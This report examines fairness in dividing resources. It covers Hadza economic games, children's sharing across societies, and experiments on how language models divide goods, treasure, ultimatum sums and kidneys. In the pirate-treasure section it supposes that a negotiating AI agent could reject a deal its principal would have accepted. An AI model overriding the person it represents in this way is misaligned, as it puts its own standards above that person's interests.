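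In 2002, 77 per cent of responders rejected offers of 10 per cent or less, and 65 per cent of all offers were rejected, compared with 24 per cent in 1998. Marlowe thinks the procedure may explain the rise, since the 2002 responders had to say in advance which offers they would refuse. But in the third-party game, only 27 per cent of onlookers would pay to punish a divider who gave nothing, and most onlookers couldn't see why they should.

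Marlowe argues that if the Hadza shared food because each person starts by cooperating and then reciprocates, proposers should have started by offering half. Instead, players gave little, rejected small offers, and ignored what happened to others. He thinks people behave this way when they don't want to share but want others to share with them. These wishes conflict in camp, where someone without meat can see that others have it and ask for some. In the game, nobody can see the coins or ask for them.

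Findings on camp size give this idea some support. Marlowe reports more bickering and more persistent demands for food in larger camps, and responders there held out for higher offers in 2002. When he pooled the 1998 and 2002 results, people in larger camps also offered more, with correlations of 0.34 in the dictator game and 0.32 in the ultimatum game. But in 2002 alone, camp size did not predict offers.

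A better test lets players take as well as give. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, ran such a game with 117 Hadza adults. According to Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, each player saw their own photograph and a face-down photograph of an unnamed campmate. Players began with either 8 tokens to the campmate's 4, or 4 to the campmate's 8. They could then privately give tokens, take tokens or leave the split unchanged. Each token was worth a dried banana chip.

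Of the players who started ahead, 41 per cent gave something and 30 per cent took more. Of those who started behind, 59 per cent took tokens, often more than the two that would have made the shares equal. Overall, the most common choice was to take everything. The average division came close to the way the Hadza share food in camp only when players started behind.

In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, many Hadza disliked being behind much more than being ahead. But the model can't explain all the choices. Under it, everyone who started with 4 of the 12 tokens should have taken at least two, because each of those two would have added to their income and shrunk the shortfall. About 41 per cent took none. Players could also reach the same divisions from either starting point, so anyone who cared only about the result should have ended up with the same division whichever way they started. Many players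 seem to have felt that a campmate's starting tokens were to some extent the campmate's own.

Players did not become generous when food replaced coins, so unfamiliarity with money can't be the main reason for the low offers. Privacy is a more likely explanation, because the experiment deliberately removed the onlookers who put pressure on people in camp. The results therefore show what people want in private, not what they think others may rightly demand of them.

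### Does forager equality rest on self-interest?

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) use evidence like this to argue, in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, that a society should be called egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and autonomy, whether or not anyone values equality. They say that people in such societies demand shares, pool risks, put down people who boast and leave when someone bullies them, mainly for their own benefit.

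Researchers also find inequality among foragers in leadership, gender, age, land and other matters. Some Ju/'hoansi families controlled the hunting grounds around waterholes. The Bayaka of central Africa bought, sold and hoarded ritual knowledge. The Hadza give better hunters more respect, though they don't let them keep all the meat they catch.

Stibbard Hawkes says that Hadza food sharing produces more equal results than many market economies do, but that it takes effort and a good deal of grumbling. He told Dolan that journalists misread this research when they report it as proof that forager equality is a myth.

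Self-interest more easily explains why people ask for meat than why hunters give it up. A hunter could refuse one neighbour, but he gives in partly because the rest of the camp would side with the neighbour. They might do so because they expect to ask for meat themselves soon, because they think the neighbour is entitled to a share, or both. Smith and colleagues accept that shared norms of fairness, as well as demands, could sustain food sharing. To tell the camp's two possible motives apart, researchers would need to know whether people support a claim when they will never need to make a similar one.

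Contact with markets may weaken demands to share. Hadza with more experience of schools, wage work and Swahili-speaking society were somewhat more willing to let a campmate have more than they had. In the 15-population study, people who bought more of their food made larger offers to anonymous partners. If both findings hold, trade could make people more generous to strangers while making them less insistent that neighbours share with them.

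Sharing on demand also depends on who can make demands. Meliou and Ramoglou argue in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a reply to Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, that people in the same circumstances don't all have the same opportunities, because their social positions affect how well they can use these methods. The Agta of the Philippines share food widely, but parents there arranged their children's marriages and discriminated heavily against orphans, who had nobody to press their claims.

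## How children in different societies learn to share

Adults in different societies divide things differently, so children must learn their own society's way. Studies of children can show which reactions appear early in many societies, and at what age reactions begin to differ between societies.

Researchers had a fairly clear picture of Western children before they studied other societies. *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies* (Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that infants expect a windfall to be split evenly and that most three-year-olds say everyone should get the same. Children begin to act on this later when it means giving something up. In an earlier American study, children of every age from 4 to 8 turned down offers that gave them less than another child, but only the eight-year-olds turned down offers that gave them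 more.

### Refusing treats to avoid an unequal split

To test whether this order holds elsewhere, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), recruited 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat face to face with a device between them. An experimenter put small treats on two trays, one for each child, and one of the children chose which of two handles to pull. The green handle tipped the treats into both children's bowls, while the red handle tipped them into a bowl in the middle, so neither child got any.

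Half the offers gave each child one treat. The rest were unequal. For some deciders, they always gave one treat to the decider and four to the other child (1–4), and for others they always gave four to the decider and one to the other child (4–1). The researchers looked for children who refused unequal offers more often than equal ones, so a child who just liked pulling the red handle didn't count as disliking inequality.

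If a child refuses, both children get nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, accepting 1–4 has a utility of 1 − 3α, so a child refuses it if α is above one third. Accepting 4–1 has a utility of 4 − 3β, so a child refuses it only if β is above 1.33, which is higher than their model allows.

Children in all seven societies came to refuse splits that gave them one and another child four (disadvantageous inequity aversion). They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico. Children refused the reverse split, which gave them four and the other child one (advantageous inequity aversion), only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, where this began several years later than the first kind of refusal.

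Children may start refusing 4–1 offers later than 1–4 offers partly because refusing 4–1 means giving up four treats, while refusing 1–4 means giving up only one. A young child might dislike both offers equally but be willing to give up only one treat. An experiment in which both refusals meant giving up the same number of treats would show how much of the delay comes from this difference.

### Fairness, status or reputation

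Blake and colleagues offer two explanations for why children refuse to get less than another child. They may be applying a norm of equality, at first only when it protects them, or protecting their status against a competitor. If status is the reason, children should start refusing at a younger age where they compete more. The Mexican children came from a Maya village of about 500 people, and many of the pairs already knew each other, so they may have felt less rivalry. Amir and colleagues mention that some refusals may just express disappointment, because children also turn down the smaller of two payoffs when no other child is there to receive the larger one.

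To explain why some children refuse 4–1, Blake and colleagues suggest that Western societies press norms of equality on children earlier. The Ugandan children don't obviously fit this explanation, but their schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues point out that testing other Ugandan communities would show whether this contact matters. Huppert's *Flexible Fairness* (2022) cites a study by Paulus in which Ugandan children showed less inequity aversion than American children, so one set of villages may not be typical of the country.

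The seven sites give little support to the suggestion that market integration, which is associated with larger offers among adults, also teaches children to refuse an advantage. Ugandan children from farming villages refused 4–1 splits in their own favour, while Senegalese children from Dakar, a city of three million people with an economy of trade, services and fishing, did not.

The children could also have been thinking of their reputations. Western parents tend to encourage independence, which may make children care sooner about how their peers see them. A decider who refused four treats may have objected to the inequality, or may have been embarrassed to accept them with the other child sitting opposite.

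### What the reaction times add

Choices alone can also mislead in another way. Suppose children of all ages dislike a 1–4 split equally but have a habit of accepting whatever an adult offers. If older children take longer to decide, they may overcome the habit and refuse the split more often, even though they have the same preferences as younger children.

Amir and colleagues examined this by timing each decision in videos of 807 of the children and fitting a drift-diffusion model, which treats deciding as gathering evidence until there is enough to choose. The model estimates how strongly a child prefers to accept or refuse, how much evidence the child needs, whether the child leans towards one handle from the start, and how long the child takes to see the treats and move. Children in the United States needed the least evidence to decide, and those in Canada and Senegal needed the most.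 But children's responses to inequality differed between ages and countries mainly because their preferences differed.

In this analysis, Ugandans aged 7 to 9 preferred equality to 4–1, as did Americans and Canadians aged 10 to 12. Older Ugandans did not reliably show this preference, so the evidence from Uganda is weaker than the original result suggests. By 10 to 12, children in all six countries with data preferred equality to 1–4 equally strongly. Mexico had no usable data for that age group.

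The reanalysis used data from the same children, so it doesn't replicate the original experiment. It also can't show why children preferred to refuse, since a wish to avoid looking greedy would also appear in the model as a preference. The children's explanations included "we should both have the same amount" and "I didn't want them to get more", and the frequency of each kind of reason varied between societies.

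### Rewarding the child who did more

In the treat game neither child had earned anything, but for *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello had pairs of children work for their rewards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fair Is Fair, But Not Everywhere*, the children were 4 to 11 years old, and some came from German suburbs. Others were ≠Akhoe Hai||om, who forage in rural Namibia and sometimes work for wages, or Samburu, who live in rural Kenya mainly by raising livestock and gardening, and whose elders hold authority.

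Pacific Standard's *How Children From Different Societies Divvy Up Rewards* explains that the children fished in pairs for magnetic cubes in a game the researchers had rigged. In one condition, one child caught three times as many of the 12 cubes as the other. In another, each caught six. In a third, the researchers handed the children unequal numbers of cubes instead. The pair then exchanged the cubes for 12 sweets and divided them as they liked.

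When one child had caught 9 cubes and the other 3, equity would give them 9 and 3 sweets. The German children divided the sweets in proportion to what each had caught. The Hai||om children usually split them evenly, giving merit only a small role. The Samburu children ignored merit, and their divisions ranged from an even split to no sharing. Tomasello writes in BOLD's *Some basic notions of fairness are culturally constructed* that the Samburu divided most unequally of the three groups when both children had contributed the same.

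The children were dividing their own rewards, so self-interest may have affected the result. Some Samburu children who kept everything may have thought it fair, while others may just have wanted the sweets. It is also unclear whether the German children's proportional shares were fair, because the rigged cubes decided who caught more. Someone who knew about the trick and followed Konow's accountability principle might have preferred six sweets each.

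*Preschoolers’ Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies* (Chevallier, Xu and colleagues, 2015) asked 81 Chinese and Japanese children to divide cookies between two characters in a story, with no stake of their own. The children were about five years old and came from preschools in Shanghai and Osaka. In the story, two friends start baking together, but one gets bored and goes off to play with a doll while the other finishes the work. Each child then had three cookies to give to the friends. Children could at first leave some over, but the experimenter then asked who should get any that were left, so the final division had to be unequal.

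| Division | Japan (39 children) | China (42 children) |
|---|---|---|
| One cookie each at first | 29 | 18 |
| More for the worker at first | 6 | 19 |
| More for the worker in the end | 28 | 35 |

When children had to give an extra cookie to someone, 72 per cent of the Japanese and 83 per cent of the Chinese children gave it to the harder worker, compared with 74 per cent of Western children in an earlier study. Most children who could explain their choice mentioned who had done more of the baking. But they may have chosen the harder worker because they liked that person better, not because they thought it was fair, or they may have thought it was the less unfair of two bad options.

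The two groups differed in what they chose freely. Most Japanese children left a cookie over to keep the friends equal, as Western children had, while nearly half the Chinese children rewarded the worker straight away. A scale from individualism to collectivism would not predict this. It places Japan closer to the West than China is, but it also implies that Chinese children should prefer equality. Chevallier and colleagues suggest schooling as one reason. The Shanghai preschool taught that those who do better deserve better rewards, and Japanese schools stress this less. That is plausible, but the study included only one preschool in each country.

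### Poor, hardworking and injured children

Huppert reports a much larger study, in which children in 13 countries divided four candies between two imaginary children. The researchers tested 2,696 children aged 4 to 11 and analysed the answers of the 2,163 who could repeat the instructions. Each child made three decisions. In one, one recipient had hardly any candies and the other had lots. In another, one had done all their work and the other had played all day. In a third, one had a broken leg and the other didn't.

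In this study, "equity" means any unequal division that favours the poor, hardworking or injured child. In this report's terms, only the hardworking child's extra candies reward merit, while the injured child's respond to need. A child who gives all four candies to the poor recipient may be responding to need or trying to make the two recipients' final totals equal.

The researchers scored each split by subtracting the other recipient's candies from those of the poor, hardworking or injured child. An equal split scores 0, a 3–1 split in that child's favour scores 2, and giving that child everything scores 4. The table gives the average scores of 11-year-olds in seven countries, with each country's individualism on Hofstede's scale.

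| Country | Individualism | Poor child | Hardworking child | Injured child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Norway | 69 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkey | 37 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Jordan | 30 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| China | 20 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Colombia | 13 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Cuba | 12 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Each average comes from only 10 to 34 children, but the broad pattern also appears in the full sample. Children favoured the poor recipient most, then the hardworking one, and the injured one least. Injury may have counted for so little because candy doesn't help a broken leg.

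Older children favoured all three recipients more, though their support for the injured child levelled off at about age 8. Huppert describes this as a general shift away from equality. But four-year-olds in Argentina, Cuba, Turkey and the United States already gave the poor child about two candies more than the rich one, while those in South Africa gave the two roughly the same.

Children in more individualist countries favoured poor and hardworking recipients more, but the effect was small. A difference of one standard deviation in a country's individualism changed the score for the poor child by 0.15, compared with 0.63 for the same difference in age. Eleven-year-olds in Colombia and Cuba, two of the most collectivist of the 13 countries, favoured the poor child about as much as American children did.

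Children in collectivist countries also seemed to favour the injured child more in this study, but that result disappeared when the researchers left out Jordan and Cuba, where they had not varied the order of the three decisions. It also did not appear when they analysed the injury decisions separately. The claim that children in individualist countries abandon equality at a younger age did not hold without Jordan and Cuba either.

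The children in this study gave up nothing of their own. In another experiment that Huppert reports, children from three countries shared their own resources with a hungry or a full recipient. Older children gave more to the hungry one, regardless of how hungry they were themselves.

### How adults treat children's luck

Huppert's study did not include cases in which one child was simply luckier than another, and these are the cases adults in different countries disagree about most. *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children* (Cappelen, Falch and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which adults in Shanghai and Norway rewarded two children. The Shanghai adults left twice as much inequality as the Norwegians. In both places, adults accepted more inequality between older children than between younger ones, and the most between adults.

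Tungodden told Science Norway that the study found nearly as much acceptance of inequality from luck "in Chinese five-year-olds" as among Chinese adults, and almost none in Norway. This finding is about how adults treated five-year-olds, who only did the task. It suggests that Chinese and Norwegian children grow up seeing adults respond to luck very differently, which could be one way they come to disagree about it later. It doesn't show that they already disagree at five.

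### Children who punish on someone else's behalf

A child who refuses to get less may be acting from envy, so researchers also study children who have no part in the division. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (2025), tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. The children learned how an absent child had divided six rewards with another absent child, either 3–3 or 6–0. They could let the division stand or cancel it, in which case neither absent child got anything. To cancel, some children had to give up one of their own rewards, while others gave up nothing.

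In all six countries, children cancelled selfish 6–0 splits more often than equal 3–3 splits. Part of the difference may come from children not wanting to hurt the recipient, who lost three rewards when they cancelled an equal split but nothing when they cancelled a selfish one. Still, in most countries, children were willing to give up something of their own to stop a selfish split, since having to do so made no reliable difference to their decisions.

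The effect of age varied more. Older children distinguished more sharply between selfish and equal divisions in Canada, India, Peru and the United States. In Uganda, younger children often cancelled both kinds of division, and older ones were most likely to punish selfishness when they had to give something up to do it. McAuliffe and colleagues speculate that giving something up may make it acceptable there to interfere in other people's business. In Vanuatu, children in an urban area on Efate often punished selfishness, while those on rural Tanna, where people live by subsistence gardening, rarely punished anyone. This resembles the finding that adults punish more in larger communities, but the Tanna children were also about two years older on average. The researchers had not predicted either pattern.

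Afterwards, the researchers asked the children outside Vanuatu about norms. About 94 per cent showed an equal split as the right way to divide six things, and 96 per cent said that keeping all six was not OK. Children in India and Uganda were less likely than those in Canada to choose the equal split. But every child had already watched six equal and six selfish divisions, which may have suggested what the adults were interested in.

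*Children across societies punish unfairness*, the team's summary, argues that a reaction found fairly early in children from many cultures is probably a core part of being human. The age range makes this less persuasive, because children of 8 or 10 have had years of instruction. All the places the team studied also had formal schooling.

### When societies diverge

Across these studies, children nearly everywhere come to object to getting less than another child, and as onlookers they object to someone keeping everything. Societies differ much more in whether children will give up an advantage of their own, and in how much they think a child who did more should get. These societies seem to diverge in middle childhood. Huppert cites a 2013 study by Bailey House and others of children and adults in six societies, in which young children behaved similarly and differences appeared as older children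 took up local norms.

In later experiments by House and colleagues, which McAuliffe and colleagues describe, children in Argentina, Ecuador, Germany, India and the United States heard what the right way to share was, and changed their own sharing to match. In a second study, children saw someone choose between an equal split and keeping everything, and heard either that punishing selfishness was good, that punishing equal sharing was good, or that both were acceptable. The messages affected whom they punished, but children followed the one against selfishness more readily, which suggests that they accept some norms more easily than others. These experiments are better evidence of learning than a comparison between countries, because the researchers controlled what the children heard.

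A local norm can also favour taking everything. The Jacobs Foundation describes a study in which children watched others play a game where the players could take turns getting resources. The German children unanimously said that taking turns was right, while most of the Kenyan children said that the child who monopolised the resources had played correctly. If the Samburu children who kept all their sweets thought the same way, they may have been following a local rule.

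In the treat game, Amir and colleagues found that the children's country explained their behaviour better than whether the pair were friends or acquaintances. But that measure puts two strangers in Boston in the same category as two children in a village of 500 who say they aren't friends, though the village children will probably meet again.

Schooling is harder to rule out. The Ugandan children in the treat game came from schools with Western visitors, and the Shanghai preschool rewarded performance. The children in Huppert's 13-country study all lived in cities, and most were recruited through schools. Children who have spent years in classrooms may have learned similar rules about sharing from their teachers, whatever their parents do at home.

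The evidence includes almost no foragers' children, who could help separate these influences. Blake and colleagues tested no foragers, herders or small-scale gardeners, and the Hai||om are the only group in any of these experiments that gets part of its food by foraging. Blake and colleagues also warn that children who accept an advantage may start to refuse it as adolescents or adults. This may not happen everywhere, since more than half of the Hadza adults who started ahead in the token game gave nothing to the campmate who had less.

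## How language models divide resources

Language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, and companies then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. It is hard to predict which rule for dividing resources a model will follow after this training, so researchers test models by asking them to divide something or judge a share. They usually repeat each test many times because a model's answers vary.

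### Criteria from the theory of fair division

Three of the studies use criteria from fair division, a field between economics and computer science, instead of equality, equity and need. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates several of these criteria with three goods that can't be split, such as a lamp, a rug and a clock. Person A values them at 45, 20 and 35, and person B values them at 35, 40 and 25, so the set is worth 100 to each.

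| A gets | B gets | Worth to A | Worth to B | Criterion it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Lamp | 35 | 35 | Equitable |
| Lamp | Rug | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| Lamp | Rug, clock | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Lamp, clock | Rug | 80 | 40 | Greatest total |

- **Equitable:** each person's share is worth the same to them. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with equity. It is equality measured in satisfaction, like the division of grapefruit that gave Jones and Smith the same benefit.
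- **Envy-free:** nobody would rather have someone else's share.
- **Maximin:** the person who does worst does as well as possible.
- **Proportional:** each of n people gets at least 1/n of what everything is worth to them, which here is 50. No division of these goods achieves this. A needs at least two of them to reach 50, and the one left for B is worth at most 40.

The equitable and envy-free divisions both discard something. An envy-free division of everything may not exist, so researchers often settle for one that is envy-free up to one good, meaning that any envy would disappear if the envied person gave up a single item. In the third row, A would prefer the rug and clock together (55) to the lamp (45), but would not prefer either one alone.

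None of these criteria considers what people contributed, and need matters only if it affects how much they value things.

### Models as planners

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten such problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking each model 100 times for the fairest division. Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put the same problems to people in 2007. In one of them, the perfectly equitable division met no other criterion. A third of people chose it, but GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

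Another problem included 5 units of money to divide along with three goods. A valued the goods at 45, 30 and 25, B at 35, 40 and 25, and C at 50, 5 and 45. If A gets the first good, B the second and C the third, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving B the money makes all three worth 45. Fifty-five per cent of people chose this division, but it appeared in only 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'. Giving the money to C instead would stop C envying A, but only 13 per cent of people did that.

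The models' explanations suggest that they handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total value and sometimes an envy-free division, but seldom an equitable one. When Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a list of ready-made divisions, GPT-4o picked the equitable one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never did. At least for GPT-4o and Claude, the divisions they produced poorly predicted the ones they would pick.

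Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger scale. They generated problems at random, typically with five people and 15 goods, and asked the models only to divide the goods "fairly". The table compares the models' divisions with those of an algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares.

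| Planner | Share of the greatest possible total | Envy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm | 86% | 100% |

A score of 100 per cent means the division is envy-free up to one good. A score of 35 per cent means someone values their own share at only 35 per cent of another person's, even after one item is removed from the other person's share. The models' divisions produced 6 to 8 points more total value than the algorithm's but did far worse on envy.

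The models divided heirlooms among siblings in much the same way as machines among company teams, though they got only a brief description of each setting. People, however, often change rules with the setting, as the Malaysian employees did when they used merit for promotion and need for training.

Cookson and colleagues then defined envy-freeness up to one good and asked the models for it. This helped somewhat, but the models still shifted towards maximising total value when the two goals conflicted more. When the researchers set the same task as a purely mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer did this, but Claude still did. They therefore advise users to state a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fair", because it seems to bring in the model's own assumptions.

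The models may seem to favor the greatest total partly because it is easy to compute. The prompts told them to answer without showing any reasoning. The greatest total can be found by giving each good to whoever values it most, whereas checking for envy requires comparing whole shares. But GPT-4o and Gemini did better on the mathematical version, also without showing any reasoning, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

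### Models with a share of their own

Unlike a planner, an AI agent negotiating for someone has something to gain from the division. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of one of four pirates who have found ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the pirate values all the treasure at 236 and gets a trophy and a jacket it values at 73. That is more than a proportional share, which would be 59, though another pirate may have got something better.

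The researchers gave each model the same questions that 150 people had answered, in the same order. Their main results cover Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller 70B version of DeepSeek. When people could see what everyone else had got, they accepted 86 per cent of the shares that were proportional or met a slightly weaker standard. Phi-4 accepted 69 per cent, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 14 per cent. Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, and other kinds less often.

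Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. A person skimming ten prices may miss that another pirate's share adds up to more, which a model can find by doing the sum. Whatever the reason, an agent with these standards could turn down a deal that the person it represents would have taken.

In another version, the pirates could swap shares, and participants knew what each swap would be worth to both sides. People made fewer than half of the swaps that would have benefited both pirates, while every model made more than 80 per cent of them. But a substantial number of people made swaps that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

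Han and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote out before answering. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it was proportional or envy-free, but when asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. The wording of a question can therefore affect which standard a model applies, even if the person asking had no standard in mind.

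Neither newer models nor extra training brought the answers much closer to people's. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, gave the same answer as the matched person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4. Han and colleagues then trained Phi-4 and Gemma on the human answers. Phi-4 improved, but mostly by learning to give the most common answer, and Gemma became much worse at the swap questions.

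### Ultimatum offers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game for imaginary sums of $10 to $10,000. The table shows average offers and the smallest shares the models would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
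| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

The models' offers vary more widely than the average offers across the 15 small-scale societies, which ran from 25 to 57 per cent. GPT-5 mini plays close to what game theory predicts for selfish players, which no human group in those studies did.

A single model's offers could vary just as much. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of 10 dollars when it played for itself, but about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Most models also offered a smaller share when more money was at stake.

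The models usually justified offers above half as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral once advised keeping 1 dollar and offering 9 for this reason. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. As with people, fear of rejection makes models' offers harder to interpret, but some models greatly overestimate the risk. The reasons a model gives don't prove how it reached an offer, though. Five of the six models were also small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

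### Kidneys, blame and rare diseases

Dickerson and colleagues gave the 14 kidney decisions already described to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models chose the less popular patient much less often than people did. In a separate set of comparisons, people tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or general health. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely took it.

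Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. This raised the share of human decisions the models predicted correctly by up to about 20 percentage points. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

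Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In their story, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Reasoning models did so in 9 per cent of answers and non-reasoning models in 25 per cent. Nearly all the models preferred to choose at random.

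In a related story, the models rated a patient about as responsible for such habits as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42 for people. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but chose the patient with the habit about a fifth of the time.

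The study also varied whether the patient could have known the risks, so it comes closest among these experiments to testing luck against merit. People's answers hardly changed, but the models held patients who had no access to the information much less responsible, as Konow's accountability principle would suggest. Models without extended reasoning favoured the patient with no bad habit in 37 per cent of answers when the other patient had known the risk, and in 13 per cent when the other could not have known. Reasoning models mostly ignored responsibility when they allocated the kidney, regardless of how much they had assigned.

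Treating a rare disease often sets one patient's needs against a shared budget. For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 208 cases, which people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed. Each case offered two defensible actions that served different values, such as the patient's welfare and justice. Eleven models had to answer each case with a single letter: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.

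Every model chose justice more often than any other value, in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where justice was an option. Zhao and colleagues classed most of these choices as equality and concluded that models favour equal distribution over need. But they applied that label to concerns about whether a very expensive therapy takes too much of a limited budget. Such concerns have little to do with equal shares, since someone might refuse a treatment costing 2 million dollars a year because the money would help more patients elsewhere.

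Also, a committee decided most of the cases where justice was at stake. The odds that a model chose the patient's autonomy were nearly six times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. There are no answers from doctors or patients to the same cases, so it is hard to tell whether people would have chosen differently.

### Welfare in one study, equality in another

GPT-4o reached 92 per cent of the possible total in the goods experiment and chose justice in about 69 per cent of eligible rare-disease cases. Differences between the models tested therefore can't fully explain the contrast between the studies.

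How language models divide resources depends partly on whether there is a total to maximise. In the goods problems, every item has a number for each person, and the highest number is easy to find. In the kidney story about blame, Hosseini and colleagues made the two patients otherwise identical and equalised the medical effects of their habits. Either choice did the same good, so maximising benefit favoured neither patient, and choosing at random gave both an equal chance. The patients in Dickerson's study differed in age and drinking, which could affect how much good a kidney would do, and the models chose decisively between them.

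This suggests a simple rule of choosing the greater benefit if there is one and otherwise giving equal chances. One small piece of evidence is consistent with this. When the blame story involved a hip replacement, which smoking makes harder to recover from, models favoured the non-smoker in 23 per cent of answers, compared with 16 per cent for a kidney. But the difference came from a few models and was not statistically significant.

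GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked equitable divisions from a list even when other options had a greater total, so a rule of maximizing the total can't explain all their choices. Models' answers seem to depend heavily on whether they construct a division, choose one from a list or judge their own share, so a result from one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

### Can a model divide as another society would?

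González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to make GPT-3.5 play the dictator and ultimatum games as a member of the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane', Aché, Orma or Yanomami. For each society, they searched the web, had a model write a cultural profile from the results, and told GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member. In each game, GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to every split from 0 to 100 per cent, 100 times.

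The simulated societies differed from each other, broadly in the expected direction. The Machiguenga and Tsimane' agents, for example, were more selfish than the Aché agents. Without a profile, GPT-3.5 was more generous than Western participants usually are. The simulated players also refused more offers than real ones did, which is a serious error because real Aché and Tsimane' responders refused none.

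Even a close match would be hard to interpret. Researchers published results for five of these societies long before GPT-3.5 existed, so its training text may include them, and the web pages behind the profiles may mention them too. The model could then be repeating published Machiguenga offers, for example, rather than predicting them. Only the Yanomami had no published results, so the model's results for them could not be checked. González Bonorino and colleagues say the best test would be to simulate a society first and then run the experiment there.

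Asking one "typical member" 100 times also leaves out differences between people in the same society, which accounted for most of the variation in the real ultimatum offers.

The studies that compare models with humans relied mostly on Western participants. The pirate answers came mainly from the United States and Canada, and participants in the kidney studies were also largely Western. None of these experiments had a model divide money that one person had earned or won in a lottery, the choice on which people in Norway and China differ so much. Even if a model matched the average American on every question here, that would not show whose view of luck it would follow.

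## Whether agreeing on fairness tells an AI how to divide

Hardly anyone would object if an employer told an AI system to divide pay fairly. Most people would probably also accept a more exact principle that goes back to Aristotle, which is to treat like cases alike and unlike cases in proportion to their relevant differences. But an AI that followed this principle perfectly still couldn't work out how to divide 12 dollars between A, who made 8 units, and B, who made 4 and needs 9 dollars for medicine.

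### Four missing settings

Before the principle can determine a division, someone has to decide which differences are relevant, how much weight each one gets, who belongs to the group, and what to do when facts are missing. The table gives two possible answers to each question and the resulting divisions.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which differences count? | Output: A $8, B $4 | Need: A $3, B $9 |
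| How much weight does each get? | 80% output, 20% need: A $7, B $5 | Half each: A $5.50, B $6.50 |
| Who belongs to the group? | A and B, equally: $6 each | A, B and their neighbour C, equally: $4 each |
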